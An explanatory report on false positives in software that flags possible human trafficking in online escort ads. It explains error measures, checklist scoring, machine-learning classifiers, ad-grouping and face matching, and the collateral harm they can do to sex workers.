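# False Positives and Collateral Harm in the Automated Detection of Human Trafficking Online

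## What trafficking means, and how a detector's errors are counted

Human trafficking means recruiting, moving or holding a person for exploitation by force, fraud or coercion. Some of it leaves traces online, because traffickers use the internet to find victims and, in the sex trade, customers. For more than a decade, police forces, charities, websites and researchers have used software to pick out online ads and messages that may involve a victim. These systems produce flags, which mark an ad, message, account or person as possibly linked to trafficking.

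A flag is a false positive when it falls on someone who is neither a victim nor a trafficker. On sites that carry ads for in-person sexual services, the people wrongly flagged are often sex workers, meaning people who sell sexual services and are not trafficking victims. Many of them are migrants. They can lose their income, their housing or their right to stay in a country after a police visit or an account closure. Collateral harm is harm of this kind to people who were never the target. Weighing it against the benefit of finding victims requires a definition of trafficking and a way to count errors.

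### The legal definitions

The US Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000 defines sex trafficking as recruiting, harbouring, transporting, providing or obtaining a person for a commercial sex act, if force, fraud or coercion induces the act or if the person is under 18. A prosecutor therefore does not have to show force if the person is 17. *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich, 2022), a study with funding from the US Department of Justice, used this definition to sort real cases.

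The UN definition, from the Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons of the same year, is wider than the US one. Its list of improper means includes threats, abduction, deception and the abuse of "a position of vulnerability", a phrase that has no direct counterpart in the US wording and that some readers interpret more broadly than others. The purposes it covers include forced labour, slavery, servitude and the removal of organs, as well as sexual exploitation. If a trafficker has used any of the listed means, the victim's consent is legally irrelevant. The treaty does not require improper means when the victim is a child.

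A reader cannot tell from an ad whether either definition is met. An escort ad typically consists of a few lines of text, some photographs, a city and a phone number. It does not record why the person is in the trade, and the age is whatever the author typed. A trafficker who writes an ad has every reason to describe a willing adult. In the UK Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Behind the Profile*, survivors described traffickers and abusive partners who wrote the profiles, arranged the bookings and kept the money; some of the women had not known that they were on a website. An independent sex worker may also take five years off her age to attract clients, or have a friend with better English write the text, so her ad can be identical to one written by a trafficker.

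Even a police file does not always show whether a case was trafficking, and a program that analyzes only the ad has far less information. Lugo-Graulich's team collected 1,586 ads from 318 investigated cases in seven US states, and for most of those cases it had outside records to check against the legal definition. For 12% of the ads, the records had too little detail to determine whether the case was trafficking.

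### What trafficking is not

Sex workers and trafficking victims are advertised on the same websites. Buying and selling consensual sexual services is legal in England and Wales, as are the sites that carry the ads, according to a University of Leicester report available from the anti-slavery charity Unseen (2023). The National Crime Agency, Britain's police body for serious and organised crime, considers such sites almost certainly the most significant enabler of commercial sexual exploitation in the UK. In most of the United States selling sex is a crime, but that does not make it trafficking, so a detector that finds illegal sex work has not necessarily found coercion.

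Labour exploitation is broader than trafficking. An employer who underpays staff or ignores safety rules exploits them, and this becomes trafficking when the employer obtains or keeps workers by means such as force or deception. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) *Global Report on Trafficking in Persons 2026* found that, of the victims authorities detected in 2024, 40% were trafficked for sexual exploitation, 38% for forced labour and 8% for forced crime, such as work in online scam compounds, according to the press release in Desdemona Despair's *UN report* (2026). Software that scans escort ads is used to find some of the victims of sexual exploitation.

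In migrant smuggling, a migrant pays someone to get them across a border illegally. UNODC's *Up to US$509 million paid in migrant smuggling fees on sea routes* (2026) estimates that smugglers on the sea routes to Europe took up to $509 million in 2025. The deal normally ends on arrival, whereas a trafficker profits from what the person does afterwards. Trafficking also doesn't require crossing a border, and 58% of the victims whom authorities detected in 2024 were in their own country. The two crimes can overlap, for instance when a smuggler makes a migrant work off the fee in a brothel, but a foreign name or a mention of recent arrival in an ad is not by itself evidence of either.

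There are many intermediate conditions between free work and captivity. Some sex workers set their own prices, refuse whom they like and keep the money. Others pay a driver or a receptionist, or work through an agency that takes a share. Some managers take an unfair share or fine workers for turning clients away, treatment that most people would call bad employment in a restaurant kitchen. In more controlling arrangements, a partner supplies the drugs and decides when the work starts, or a manager holds a worker's passport as security for a debt that never shrinks. At the extreme, workers are beaten or locked in. The legal threshold is whether force, fraud or coercion induces the work, and careful people with the same facts can disagree about whether a given case meets it.

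Recruiters used no violence in about 80% of the trafficking cases that UNODC examined for its 2026 report, according to El Catolicismo's *ONU*, a summary in a Colombian church newspaper. They relied mainly on deception and on people's vulnerability. Someone can also post an ad freely and be under another person's control a few months later, with the same ad still online. Survivors told the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner that they had heard of subscription sites at school or university, along with discount codes for signing up and talk of glamour and financial independence. They said these sites had lowered the barriers to exploitation offline.

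### Where the ads are, and who scans them

For years, online sex ads in the United States were concentrated on one large site at a time. Craigslist, the general classifieds site, closed its adult section in 2010, and much of the advertising moved to Backpage. US authorities seized Backpage in 2018, around the time Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, a law on website liability. The ads then scattered across many smaller sites, some of them offshore and out of reach of a US subpoena.

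Several kinds of organisation now use software to read these ads. Makers of police tools run scrapers, programs that copy ads from the web into a searchable archive. Lugo-Graulich used two such tools, TellFinder, from the company Uncharted, and LEADS, from HTI Labs at Creighton University, and reports that such archives take in millions of escort ads a day. The websites screen what users post, banks search payments for patterns they associate with trafficking, and charities look for people they can help. Public bodies also analyse this material, as the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner did with data from adult services websites for a review of how well regulation works. Depending on the user, a flag can lead to anything from an offer of support to a raid, but the detector's errors are counted in the same way.

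### Four outcomes and four rates

Suppose a website carries 1,000 ads, 40 of which advertise trafficking victims. Independent knowledge of each ad's true status is called ground truth. A detector reads all the ads and flags 80. These invented numbers help define the measures people use to judge such systems.

| | Trafficking | Not trafficking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 (true positives) | 48 (false positives) | 80 |
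| Not flagged | 8 (false negatives) | 912 (true negatives) | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged ads that are real cases (32 of 80, or 40%). *Recall* is the share of real cases that the detector flags (32 of 40, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless ads that it flags (48 of 960, or 5%). The *base rate* is the share of all ads that are real cases (40 of 1,000, or 4%).

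Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, and the confusion favours the detector. Both concern the same 48 mistakes. Set against all the harmless ads they are a mere 5%, while an officer who works through the list of flags will find that 60% of them are wrong. A vendor can quote the first number and a sex workers' organisation the second, and both will be telling the truth. (The gap depends on the base rate: on a site with fewer victims, the same detector would have a lower precision.)

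Overall accuracy, the share of all ads the detector sorts correctly, is of little use here. This detector sorts 944 out of 1,000 ads correctly, or 94.4%, but a program that never flagged anything would sort 960 correctly and find no victims.

Some cells of the table are also harder to fill in than others. An agency that investigates every flagged ad can fill in the top row and calculate precision. It learns nothing about the 8 victims the detector missed, because nobody has investigated the other 920 ads. To estimate recall or the false-positive rate, it would have to investigate a sample of those ads too, or use ads from cases where a court or an investigator has already established whether trafficking took place.

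Two further choices affect the count before any software runs. The first is whether to count ads or people. Lugo-Graulich's 1,586 ads came from 318 cases, about five ads to a case, so 48 wrongly flagged ads might mean 48 people under suspicion or perhaps ten. The second is which kinds of mistreatment count as trafficking. Suppose 8 of the 48 false positives are ads for people whose manager takes most of their earnings but does not coerce them. Those flags are errors under the US definition, but a charity that regards any such arrangement as trafficking would count them as correct. Precision would then rise from 40% to 50%, although the detector had not changed.

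### The unknown base rate

No one knows what share of real ads belongs in the first column of that table. Researchers have established the truth about very few ads. Lugo-Graulich's study included 1,586, while archives grow by millions a day. A study that starts from known victims can describe their ads, but it can't show how many other ads there are for each of theirs.

Some published percentages can be mistaken for base rates. In Lugo-Graulich's sample, 79% of the ads belonged to trafficking cases and only 9% to cases that were definitely something else, but the sample came largely from closed police investigations, which police do not open at random. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner found that 59% of the ads in the British review showed three or more red flags from a checklist called the Sexual Trafficking Identification Matrix, but this figure measures how often the checklist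 raises flags, not how often ads involve trafficking. In the invented example, the detector flags 8% of the ads while the base rate is 4%, and an observer without ground truth would see only the 8%.

A sound estimate would require a random sample of ads and an independent investigation of each one. This would be expensive. It would also be intrusive, because most of the people investigated would probably be sex workers with good reason to avoid investigators.

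UNODC's global figures cannot fill the gap. Its 2026 report draws on official statistics from 152 countries with more than 95% of the world's population. These countries recorded 75,124 victims in 2024, El Catolicismo reports, and 276,925 between 2021 and 2025. The 2024 total is about the same as in 2022 and well above the nearly 50,000 that 148 countries reported for 2018, according to Scoop's *COVID-19 Impact Exposes Millions To The Risk Of Trafficking, UN Agency Says*. Taking 40% of the 2024 figure gives roughly 30,000 detected victims of sexual exploitation worldwide.

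These are counts of detected victims, not of all victims who exist (prevalence). A person is counted only if an authority finds the case and recognises it as trafficking, so the count depends on the authorities' effort and skill as well as on the amount of trafficking. In 2020 it fell by 11%, the first fall in 20 years. Reuters' *COVID-19 cut known human trafficking, but Ukraine war a risk* (2023) attributes this to the pandemic, which reduced both policing and the opportunities for trafficking, but the total alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

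The same doubt applies to the most striking trend in the new report. The rate at which authorities detect girls in sexual exploitation was 78% higher in 2024 than in 2019, and girls went from 23% to 33% of all detected victims of sexual exploitation, according to The Straits Times' *Traffickers increasingly target girls online, UN report finds* (2026). UNODC takes the rise, which appears in most regions, as a sign that the sexual exploitation of girls is growing. That may well be true, but better detection could also explain part of the rise. Between 2022 and 2024, the detection rate for girls rose by 12% while convictions for trafficking rose by 24%, and UNODC takes the increase in convictions as a sign that national authorities have become better at detecting and prosecuting cases.

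Misclassification removes other victims from the count. Bastión's *Trata de personas* (2026), an article on the report in a Uruguayan outlet, points out that people whom gangs force to run online scams often enter the records as defendants or deportees. They are then counted in the statistics for fraud instead of those for trafficking. UNODC has long said that the true number of victims could be "far higher" than the number detected, but the shortfall may differ by type of exploitation and by country.

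Dividing 30,000 by the number of sex ads on the internet would not yield a base rate, because the 30,000 leaves out every victim whom no authority has found and includes an unknown number who were never advertised online.

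## How ads and messages are turned into flags

An ad does not show whether someone coerced the person in it, so detection software looks for things that people associate with trafficking but that also have ordinary causes: certain phrases, similarity to ads that experts found suspicious, the same text under several names, a phone number that several ads share, or the face of a missing person.

### From web page to data

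Every method starts with a scraper copying an ad and other programs extracting its text, date, city, price, phone number and images. Advertisers often disguise these details. *Spotlight on AI* (2025), from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), describes traffickers who put letters between the digits of a phone number so that a search will miss it. Independent sex workers have a similar reason to avoid detection wherever selling sex is a crime.

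A cropped or compressed copy of a photo is a different file from the original. In *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level*, Freeman, Bott and colleagues (2025) reduce each photo to a perceptual hash, a short code calculated from its overall appearance, so that altered copies can still match. They also reconciled place names such as "Fort Worth" and "Ft. Worth" by hand. Before that, the software could not place the location on about 15% of the ad pages.

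An invented example will help to show what happens next. Dana and Irena are independent sex workers who rent a flat together to save money and for safety. Dana's English is better, so she answers the one phone they share and writes both ads. Irena's reads:

> Irena has just arrived in town. She is very friendly and discreet, and she will welcome you to nice private flat near station. In-calls only. Call or text any day until late.

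Dana's ad has the same wording except for the name. Each woman uses her own photos, and both charge a little less than the local norm because they have no regular clients yet. Nobody controls either of them, so a flag on either ad is a false positive.

### Counting indicators

The simplest method is a checklist. The best-documented one is the Sexual Trafficking Identification Matrix (STIM), which the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner applied to British ads. L'Hoiry, Moretti and Antonopoulos developed it by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 27 police officers, lawyers, charity workers and academics. South Yorkshire Police then tried it in a live operation, and the researchers revised it after the officers' comments (*Policing Sex Trafficking in the 'Virtual Red-Light District'*, 2022).

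The user checks one profile for each indicator on the list. Indicators include unusually explicit photographs, third-person language ("she" or "they"), spelling mistakes and broken English, low prices, a very wide range of services, phrases such as "new in town", and "in-calls only", which means clients must come to the worker. The experts took the last as a sign that someone may be restricting her movements.

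The user then adds up the points. In *Identifying Sexual Trafficking Online* (L'Hoiry, Moretti and Antonopoulos, 2021), a total of 0 to 10 means low priority, 11 to 15 means the police should consider investigating further, and 16 or more means high risk. A final item, the "X factor", covers the officer's own judgement and any other intelligence. In the South Yorkshire trial, officers and analysts scored 52 profiles and rated 13 as high priority.

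The public version of the matrix leaves out the points for each indicator. If each were worth three, Irena's ad would score 15, for third-person language, broken English, a low price, in-calls only and recent arrival. One more point for an officer's hunch would make it high risk. Yet all five indicators have innocent explanations, mostly because Irena is new to the country. The ad is in the third person and in broken English because a friend with imperfect English wrote it, and Irena charges less because she has no regular clients.

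A checklist that adds up points for each indicator measures the evidence fairly only if the indicators are roughly independent, meaning that willing sex workers who show one indicator are no more likely than others to show another. Among recent migrants, several indicators tend to occur together, so the checklist counts the same circumstance repeatedly.

L'Hoiry and colleagues do not present STIM's results as proof, and they report that one profile it marked as highly indicative of trafficking belonged to an independent sex worker. The project summary from N8PRP, the police research partnership that funded the work, warns against using STIM on its own. In *Sex Workers As Collateral Damage, Once Again*, the sex workers' collective SWARM objects to the indicators themselves and to the researchers' failure to involve sex workers. Sixteen British police forces have nevertheless adopted STIM,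 according to *New digital tool helps police forces identify potential victims of human trafficking*, a University of Sheffield press release on AlphaGalileo. One of them, Thames Valley Police, scored more than 128 ads and made 40 visits.

A person has to fill in STIM. A program could search for phrases like "just arrived" or compare prices across a city without help, but it would repeat the same double counting on every ad in the archive.

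### Classifiers that learn from labelled ads

People choose the indicators for a checklist. To build a supervised classifier, they instead label example ads as suspicious or not, and a training procedure finds the combination of features that best reproduces the labels. The usual output is a risk score. *Always lurking*, for instance, defines trafficking detection as assigning a score to a set of ads, with higher values for a greater risk of involuntary activity.

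*Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models* (Tong, Zadeh and colleagues, 2017) describes an early and influential design, the Human Trafficking Deep Network. The researchers trained it on Trafficking-10k, a set of some 10,000 ads that three annotators had labelled by how suspicious they looked. The network takes in the first 184 words of an ad and up to five of its images.

The model first replaces each word with a word vector, in this case a list of 100 numbers. The vectors came from a separate model, trained on a million other ads to predict the words around each word. Words with similar surroundings get similar vectors, so "cash" and a disguised spelling like "@a$h" should end up close together. Ready-made vectors from Wikipedia covered only 49.7% of the distinct words in Trafficking-10k, while the new ones covered 94.9%.

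A recurrent network then processes the vectors in order, updating a running memory of the text at each word. This lets it retain an important early detail through a long stretch of irrelevant description. Another layer condenses the result into 300 numbers that represent the whole text.

Tong and colleagues used an image network with 13 convolutional layers, which respond to visual patterns such as edges, textures and shapes, to turn each photo into 200 numbers. To adapt it to escort ads, they gave every photo the label of the ad it came from. A photo of a hotel bed in a suspicious ad therefore counted as suspicious, even if the annotators had judged the ad only by its text.

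The next step, fusion, combines text and images. If *h*<sub>l</sub> stands for the text numbers and *h*<sub>v</sub> for the image numbers, the network calculates their outer product:

*h*<sub>m</sub> = *h*<sub>l</sub> ⊗ *h*<sub>v</sub>

The model multiplies each of the 300 text numbers by each of the 1,000 image numbers (200 for each of five images), which gives 300,000 products. A product is large only when both of its factors are large, so the later layers can respond to combinations, such as a hotel mentioned in the text and a certain kind of room in the photo. Those layers reduce the products to 150 numbers and then to a single value between 0 and 1. If the value is above a chosen cut-off, the ad gets a flag.

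The score estimates how suspicious the ad would have looked to the annotators. Anything that tended to worry them will raise the score, whoever wrote the ad. If they distrusted hotel rooms, a woman who tours on her own and works from hotels will get a high score. An officer can see which boxes Irena ticked on a STIM form, but not why a neural network gave an ad its score. Tong and colleagues also warned that a model can learn to rely on unreliable cues, such as particular phone numbers or keywords that happen to be common in the training examples.

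Newer systems use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers relate every word in a text to every other word. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2019 study by Esfahani and colleagues that classified 10,000 ads using one such model, BERT, together with two older ways of representing text. The study's labels came from a database of phone numbers associated with trafficking victims.

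Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues trained their own versions of BERT on 19.8 million distinct texts from 240 million ads, because models trained on books and Wikipedia perform poorly on the emojis, slang and deliberate misspellings in these ads. The classifiers built on these models estimate whether the same person or business posted two texts, not whether either text involves trafficking.

Even that estimate rests on a proxy label, because nobody knows who actually posted each ad. The researchers grouped ads that shared a text or an image and assumed that each group had one poster. They then fine-tuned the models on four million sets of three texts, two from the same group and a third, from a different group, that had some vocabulary in common with the first. If two women had used the same photo of their flat, the training data would have recorded them as one poster.

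### Grouping near-duplicate ads

A trafficker who advertises several people may well write all of their ads, so the ads may resemble each other. In *InfoShield*, Lee, Vajiac and colleagues (2021) built an algorithm on this idea. They cite a survey in which 56% of victims had no say in the content of their ads, and an estimate that the average pimp has four to six victims. From this they argue that small groups of similar ads are a strong signal of trafficking.

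The two figures suggest that trafficking often produces similar ads, but a detector works only if similar ads usually come from trafficking. That depends on how often willing sex workers, agencies and spammers reuse text, which neither figure measures.

InfoShield uses only the text of the ads and works in two stages. The coarse stage looks for rare phrases of up to five words. It gives each phrase a weight that rises with its frequency in the ad and falls with the number of other ads that contain it. The second part of the weight is log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of ads and *n* is the number that contain the phrase. In a collection of a million ads, this part is about 13 (using natural logarithms) for a phrase found in two ads and 0.7 for a phrase found in half of them. The algorithm connects each ad to its highest-weighted phrases and groups all ads that are connected, directly or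 through other ads. Two ads are grouped if they share even one of these phrases, such as "nice private flat near station".

The fine stage tests whether the ads in a group really follow a common template. It relies on the principle of minimum description length, according to which the best account of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description. The cost to minimise is

*C* = *C*(*M*) + *C*(*D*|*M*)

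where *C*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to write down the templates and *C*(*D*|*M*) is the number needed to write down the ads with the templates' help. If an ad fits a template, it is enough to record where it differs. A template can also have slots, places where the ads normally vary, such as a name or a price. The algorithm keeps a template only if it lowers the total.

Dana's and Irena's ads have 32 words each. If the vocabulary contains 32,768 words, each word takes 15 bits, so the two ads take 2 × 32 × 15 = 960 bits without a template. The template takes about 497 bits (480 for the words and the rest for bookkeeping). Irena's ad then takes another 44 bits, and Dana's takes 66 because its encoding also includes the change of name. The total is 607 bits, well below 960, so the algorithm keeps the template.

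Two ads are enough to form a template, and in their tests Lee and colleagues counted every ad in a template as suspicious. InfoShield correctly detects that the two texts have a common origin, but it cannot determine why Dana wrote for Irena, and it would produce the same result if a trafficker had written both. It would also match ads from a receptionist who writes for everyone at an agency, a newcomer who copies a successful ad, or a woman who posts slightly different versions of her own ad in two cities.

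The output is easier to check than a score alone because an officer sees the common text once, with the varying parts highlighted, and can judge the whole group at a glance. Lee and colleagues also found that spam tends to form large groups of almost identical ads, which helps to distinguish it. Christos Faloutsos, one of the developers, told Mila, a Canadian AI institute, that similar ads are probably suspicious, but "it's not guaranteed".

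Other researchers have been less careful with their terms. In an earlier template-matching study from 2018, described by Freeman, Bott and colleagues, they called the source of a group of ads an "organization", which they defined as one or more people "trafficking a specific set of victims". Under that definition, Dana is a trafficker as soon as the software groups the two ads. Later systems build on InfoShield's groups. *DeltaShield* (Vajiac, Lee and colleagues, 2023) updates them as new ads arrive, and T-Net adds counts of the phone numbers and locations in each group.

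### Linking ads to a common source

Investigators connect ads by their text and also by shared phone numbers, photos and writing styles, because a hundred ads in a city might come from one person or many.

In *An Entity Resolution Approach to Isolate Instances of Human Trafficking Online*, Nagpal, Miller and colleagues (2015) worked with five million records from Backpage, then the dominant site. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that two ads came from the same source. They did not know the true sources, so they used phone numbers as proxy labels. If one ad lists number A, another lists A and B, and a third lists only B, the first and third count as a match even though they share no number. Training on such pairs forces the classifier to use other features, such as location, posting dates, special characters and long stretches of identical text.

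The classifier then adds links between ads that share no phone number. A single wrong link joins two entire groups, and if the cut-off is too low, most of the data collapses into one group. In one of the successful matches that Nagpal and colleagues present, the first ad used photos that belonged to the author of the second. The connection was real, but it was image theft, and it put the owner of the photos in the same group as the person who stole them.

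A second classifier estimated whether each group of more than 300 ads had links to trafficking, mainly from how long the group had been active, how many names appeared in it and how often images recurred. The positive examples came from expert knowledge. Dana and Irena's group would be too small at first, but if each woman reposted her ad every day, it would pass 300 ads in about five months.

The system that Freeman, Bott and colleagues describe stops before this second judgement. It treats every distinct text, image hash and phone number from the last 90 days as a point in a network and connects points that appear in the same ad. All the points joined by a chain of these connections form a component, which the researchers treat as one person or business.

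Popular logos, stolen photos and generic texts like "Available Now" create false connections that join a large share of all advertisers into one giant component. To break it up, the system estimates the probability that the same user wrote both texts in each connected pair, and cuts the connection if the probability is below a cut-off such as 0.5. It applies this filter only to the giant component.

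Dana's and Irena's ads form a small component, with two texts, two sets of photos and one phone number, so the filter never examines them. Even if it did, the connection would survive because their texts are nearly identical. Police forces and charities receive a table in which the two women appear as one entry, with a count of ads, recent contact details and the share of ads in the region. A more detailed sheet shows photos and a map of movements between states. If Irena spent a week working in another state, the sheet would show a single "individual" with two names and two faces moving between states, which is close to the standard picture of a trafficking ring.

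The table contains no trafficking score, and Freeman, Bott and colleagues let their partners decide whom to contact. They report that operations using the lists helped identify more than 60 potential victims. Even without a score, being on a list can lead to a call or a visit, so it works as a flag.

Writing style can connect ads when advertisers change their numbers and photos. Saxena's doctoral thesis from Maastricht, *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026), distinguishes two tasks. Authorship identification assigns an ad to one of a known set of advertisers. Authorship verification estimates whether two ads have the same author, so it also works for advertisers who are new to the system. Saxena's models convert ads into vectors and retrieve those closest to a given ad. A later version adds images, on the theory that advertisers also compose photos in habitual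 ways.

Phone numbers again stand in for the author's identity. In one of Saxena's datasets, they divide 87,595 Backpage ads among 5,244 advertisers. Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues doubt this division because phone numbers alone miss connections that images reveal. The opposite error occurs when two advertisers share a phone and are counted as one. Even a perfect model would not clear Dana, because it would correctly conclude that one person wrote both ads. Saxena warns that errors and biases in such systems can lead to wrongful accusations, and proposes safeguards for privacy, fairness and human oversight.

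### Matching a known person

The methods described so far are used to assess whether someone in an ad might be a victim. Matching instead searches ads for the phone number or face of a person investigators already have information about, such as a missing child or a victim in an open case.

Facial recognition software converts each photo of a face into a list of numbers, measures how far apart two lists are, and reports a possible match if the distance is small enough. WIRED's *How Facial Recognition Is Fighting Child Sex Trafficking* describes a Californian officer who saw a missing child's picture on Facebook, took a screenshot and ran it through Spotlight, a police search tool. NCMEC now uses Spotlight to compare its missing-child records with escort ads. This produced 541 positive matches in 2024. NCMEC's analysts check that the person is the missing child before they inform the police,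 but NCMEC does not report how many matches failed this check.

If a match is correct and the child is being sold for sex, US law does not require evidence of force. This makes a match much stronger evidence than wording or shared phones. For adults, a correct match identifies the person in the ad but does not show whether anyone forced them. Jones (2025), in *Testimony of Cara Jones*, told a US House subcommittee that her company had screened 60,000 missing-person records over two years and located 734 "victims" aged 13 to 25 in sex ads. That age range includes adults, who may have left home and started sex work by choice.

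Wrong matches can also occur because someone stole the missing person's photo for a fake ad, a phone company gave an old number to a new customer, or two people look alike. Resemblance matters more as the search grows. Jones puts the US market at over 75 million ads a year. Comparing 60,000 faces with one photo from each ad would take 4.5 trillion comparisons, and even a false match rate of one in a billion would produce 4,500 false matches, though reposted photos would lower the number of separate people involved. Details such as age and location have to narrow the search, and a person has to check the results.

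### What is known of the commercial police tools

Police forces mostly use these methods through commercial or charity-run products, whose makers have published little about how they work. One of these, Traffic Jam, is made by Jones's company, Marinus Analytics, which grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. It tracks more than 20 US websites and another 100 platforms in 60 countries, and over 200 public agencies subscribe. Its face search has used Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Rekognition also extracts text that advertisers place over photos.

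Marinus has added a tool for British police called STAR, which combines ad grouping, risk scores and pattern analysis to rank networks of "controlled prostitution" for attention. Jones did not tell the subcommittee which indicators raise a score, and she gave no error rate for STAR or for the missing-person search.

Jones co-wrote both the Human Trafficking Deep Network and InfoShield papers, and VentureBeat's *How AI can fight human trafficking* names Artur Dubrawski, who co-wrote the 2015 linking study, as another founder of the company. Marinus has therefore had access to classifiers, text grouping and linking for years. The papers and the testimony do not make clear which of these methods Traffic Jam uses today, or with what cut-offs.

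Thorn, a US child-protection charity, developed Spotlight with the company Digital Reasoning. Thorn told SiliconANGLE (2016) that the system combines public data from the online sex trade and uses machine learning to find the "highest risk profiles" among more than 150,000 new escort ads a day. Spotlight is now a separate non-profit and has more than 8,000 users in the United States and Canada, according to Thomson Reuters. NCMEC credits it with helping to identify more than 26,000 trafficked children in ten years, but does not say how many leads were wrong. Biometric Update's *Traffic Jam* reports that Canada's federal police have used both Spotlight and Traffic Jam.

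Uncharted has published little about how TellFinder, the tool Lugo-Graulich's team used, groups or ranks the ads in its archive. Searching that archive for a known number is simple matching and needs no risk score.

### Messages and accounts

The same methods can work on social media and messaging services, where recruitment often happens before any ad appears. A classifier can score messages that offer travel, housing and a job abroad, and a 2026 classifier does similar work on job ads. Linking software can connect accounts that share a phone number or device, and matching software can search for a known trafficker's details. The innocent explanations here differ from those for ads. An au pair agency also offers travel and housing, sisters may share a tablet, and sex workers warning each other about a violent client use many of the words a trafficking classifier would learn.

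Platforms also have information that a scraper cannot collect, such as who contacted whom and how many strangers an account wrote to in a day. But encryption can prevent them from reading the messages themselves. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, cannot read WhatsApp messages in transit because only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. On WhatsApp, it therefore depends on users' reports and on unencrypted details such as profile photos and group names.

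Meta's public rules on human exploitation ban recruitment for trafficking, among other things. They describe the content the company removes, but not the features or cut-offs its software uses to find it, and they give no error rate. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms remove far more spam than recruitment messages, so even a high error rate on recruitment messages would barely change a figure for all moderation combined.

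## Three views of automated detection

Even people who agree on how the software works disagree about whether to use it on sex ads. Tool makers, many police forces and Britain's anti-slavery commissioner believe that scanning finds victims nobody would otherwise find. Luca Giommoni, a criminologist who once worked on trafficking indicators, now argues that an ad contains too little information to tell a victim from a willing sex worker. Sex workers' organisations and Human Rights Watch think that the surveillance, and what police and websites do with its results, harms people, including some trafficking victims, and would do so even if the software never made a mistake.

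### Scanning as a way to find hidden victims

Someone under a trafficker's control rarely calls the police, and may not speak up when the police come to the door. One survivor told the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner that officers visited the premises where she worked, asked whether the women wanted to be there, and left when they all said yes. Another recalled that her exploiter sat beside her during a visit. A third ran out of the back when officers knocked, because she was afraid of them. If victims cannot identify themselves, investigators need another source of leads. Supporters of scanning point to the ads, because customers have to be able to find a woman even if her trafficker hides her from her neighbours and family.

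There are too many ads for officers to read. An officer who spent one minute on each of the 62,900 ads in the Commissioner's study would need more than 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work, and by then most of the ads would be out of date. The officer would also be unlikely to notice that a phone number had appeared on a different site three weeks earlier. The Commissioner, Eleanor Lyons, argues that only bulk analysis of the market reveals groups of ads with the same contact details.

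Lyons also thinks the present system fails victims. British authorities and charities refer possible victims to the National Referral Mechanism, the official scheme for identifying and supporting them. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of women referred as possible victims of sexual exploitation rose from 1,114 to 2,076, and the number of girls rose from 504 to 811. Yet only about 2% of the modern slavery offences police record lead to a charge or a summons. Tool makers add their own counts of victims found, such as the 26,000 children Spotlight is said to have helped identify. From this point of view, a wrong flag takes up some of an officer's time and puts a stranger through an awkward conversation, while a missed victim may go on being raped for money.

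### The Commissioner's study of British sites

Lyons published *Behind the Profile* in February 2026. It combines interviews with survivors, an automated analysis of ads and a review of the law.

The researchers interviewed 12 women who had experienced exploitation linked to adult services websites, then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts. Specialist support organisations recruited the women. They had come under someone's control in very different ways, through organised criminals, boyfriends, husbands or friends, and some came from fairly stable backgrounds. One described a husband who answered her messages, lived on her earnings and beat her. Several blamed the design of the sites. Buyers were anonymous, a third party could run a profile without any check, and tick-box menus of sexual services put pressure on women to accept acts they did not want. Bookings soon moved to WhatsApp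 or the phone, where the site's safety measures no longer applied.

The interviews are good evidence that traffickers run other people's profiles, sometimes several at once. But every interviewee was a survivor of exploitation, so their accounts cannot show what share of profiles run by someone else belong to victims.

The researchers collected 62,900 ads for women from 12 sites between 4 and 18 January 2026, including 16,126 from the largest site. The 12 sites together received nearly 42 million visits that month, including visits from abroad, according to web traffic estimates. The researchers then used software to apply STIM, the police checklist, to the ads. They could automate only 16 of its 35 indicators, because the others require someone to look at the photographs, interpret the text or know the area. Practitioners and analysts advised on which indicators to use. The software looked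 for signs such as repeated phone numbers, identical text in several profiles, references to drugs, the phrase "new to area", a very young stated age and a wide range of services.

| Indicators in the ad | Number of ads | Share of ads with at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,027 | 100% |
| 1 | 9,762 | 92.0% |
| 2 | 10,804 | 76.5% |
| 3 | 12,642 | 59.3% |
| 4 | 11,507 | 39.2% |
| 5 | 8,130 | 20.9% |
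| 6 or more | 5,028 | 8.0% |

Lyons reports at the front of the study that 59% of ads had three or more indicators and 39% had four or more. High scores appeared across the country as well as in the big cities. British was the most common stated nationality, at 21%, followed by Brazilian at 14% and Romanian at 4%. The average stated age was 25.3, though survivors warned that other people had sometimes changed the ages on their profiles.

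The table implies that the median ad has three indicators, and the mean is almost exactly three, so an ad with "three or more" is ordinary on these sites. The reason could be that exploitation is common there, but it could equally be that the indicators pick up ordinary features of sex ads, such as youth and a long list of services. The count would be the same in either case, and nobody followed up any of the ads to find out which explanation was right.

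The researchers also calculated a weighted score that gives more points to indicators practitioners consider more serious. On this measure 66.5% of the ads scored three or more, and Lyons takes the increase from 59% as a sign that serious indicators are common. But one serious indicator can be worth three points, so the share was bound to rise or stay about the same. The bands that L'Hoiry and colleagues set for the original checklist are a better comparison. Under these, police should consider investigating at 11 points, and a profile is high risk at 16. Only 699 of the 62,900 ads, or 1.1%, reached 11 points, and none reached 16. The comparison is rough because an ad could not earn points for the 19 indicators that the computer left out, but it shows that a threshold of three is far below the level at which the checklist's designers would have police consider investigating.

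Lyons acknowledges most of these limits. She writes that the presence of indicators "should not be interpreted as evidence of trafficking" and that the results depend on which 16 indicators were chosen. The data are a snapshot, some ads may have been out of use, and one woman may have advertised on several sites, so the 62,900 ads are not a count of women. She also says the analysis probably understates the risk, because it omits more than half of the indicators and covers only some of the sites. Including more indicators would raise the number found per ad, but it would improve the estimate of exploitation only if the extra indicators were more common in victims' ads than in other people's.

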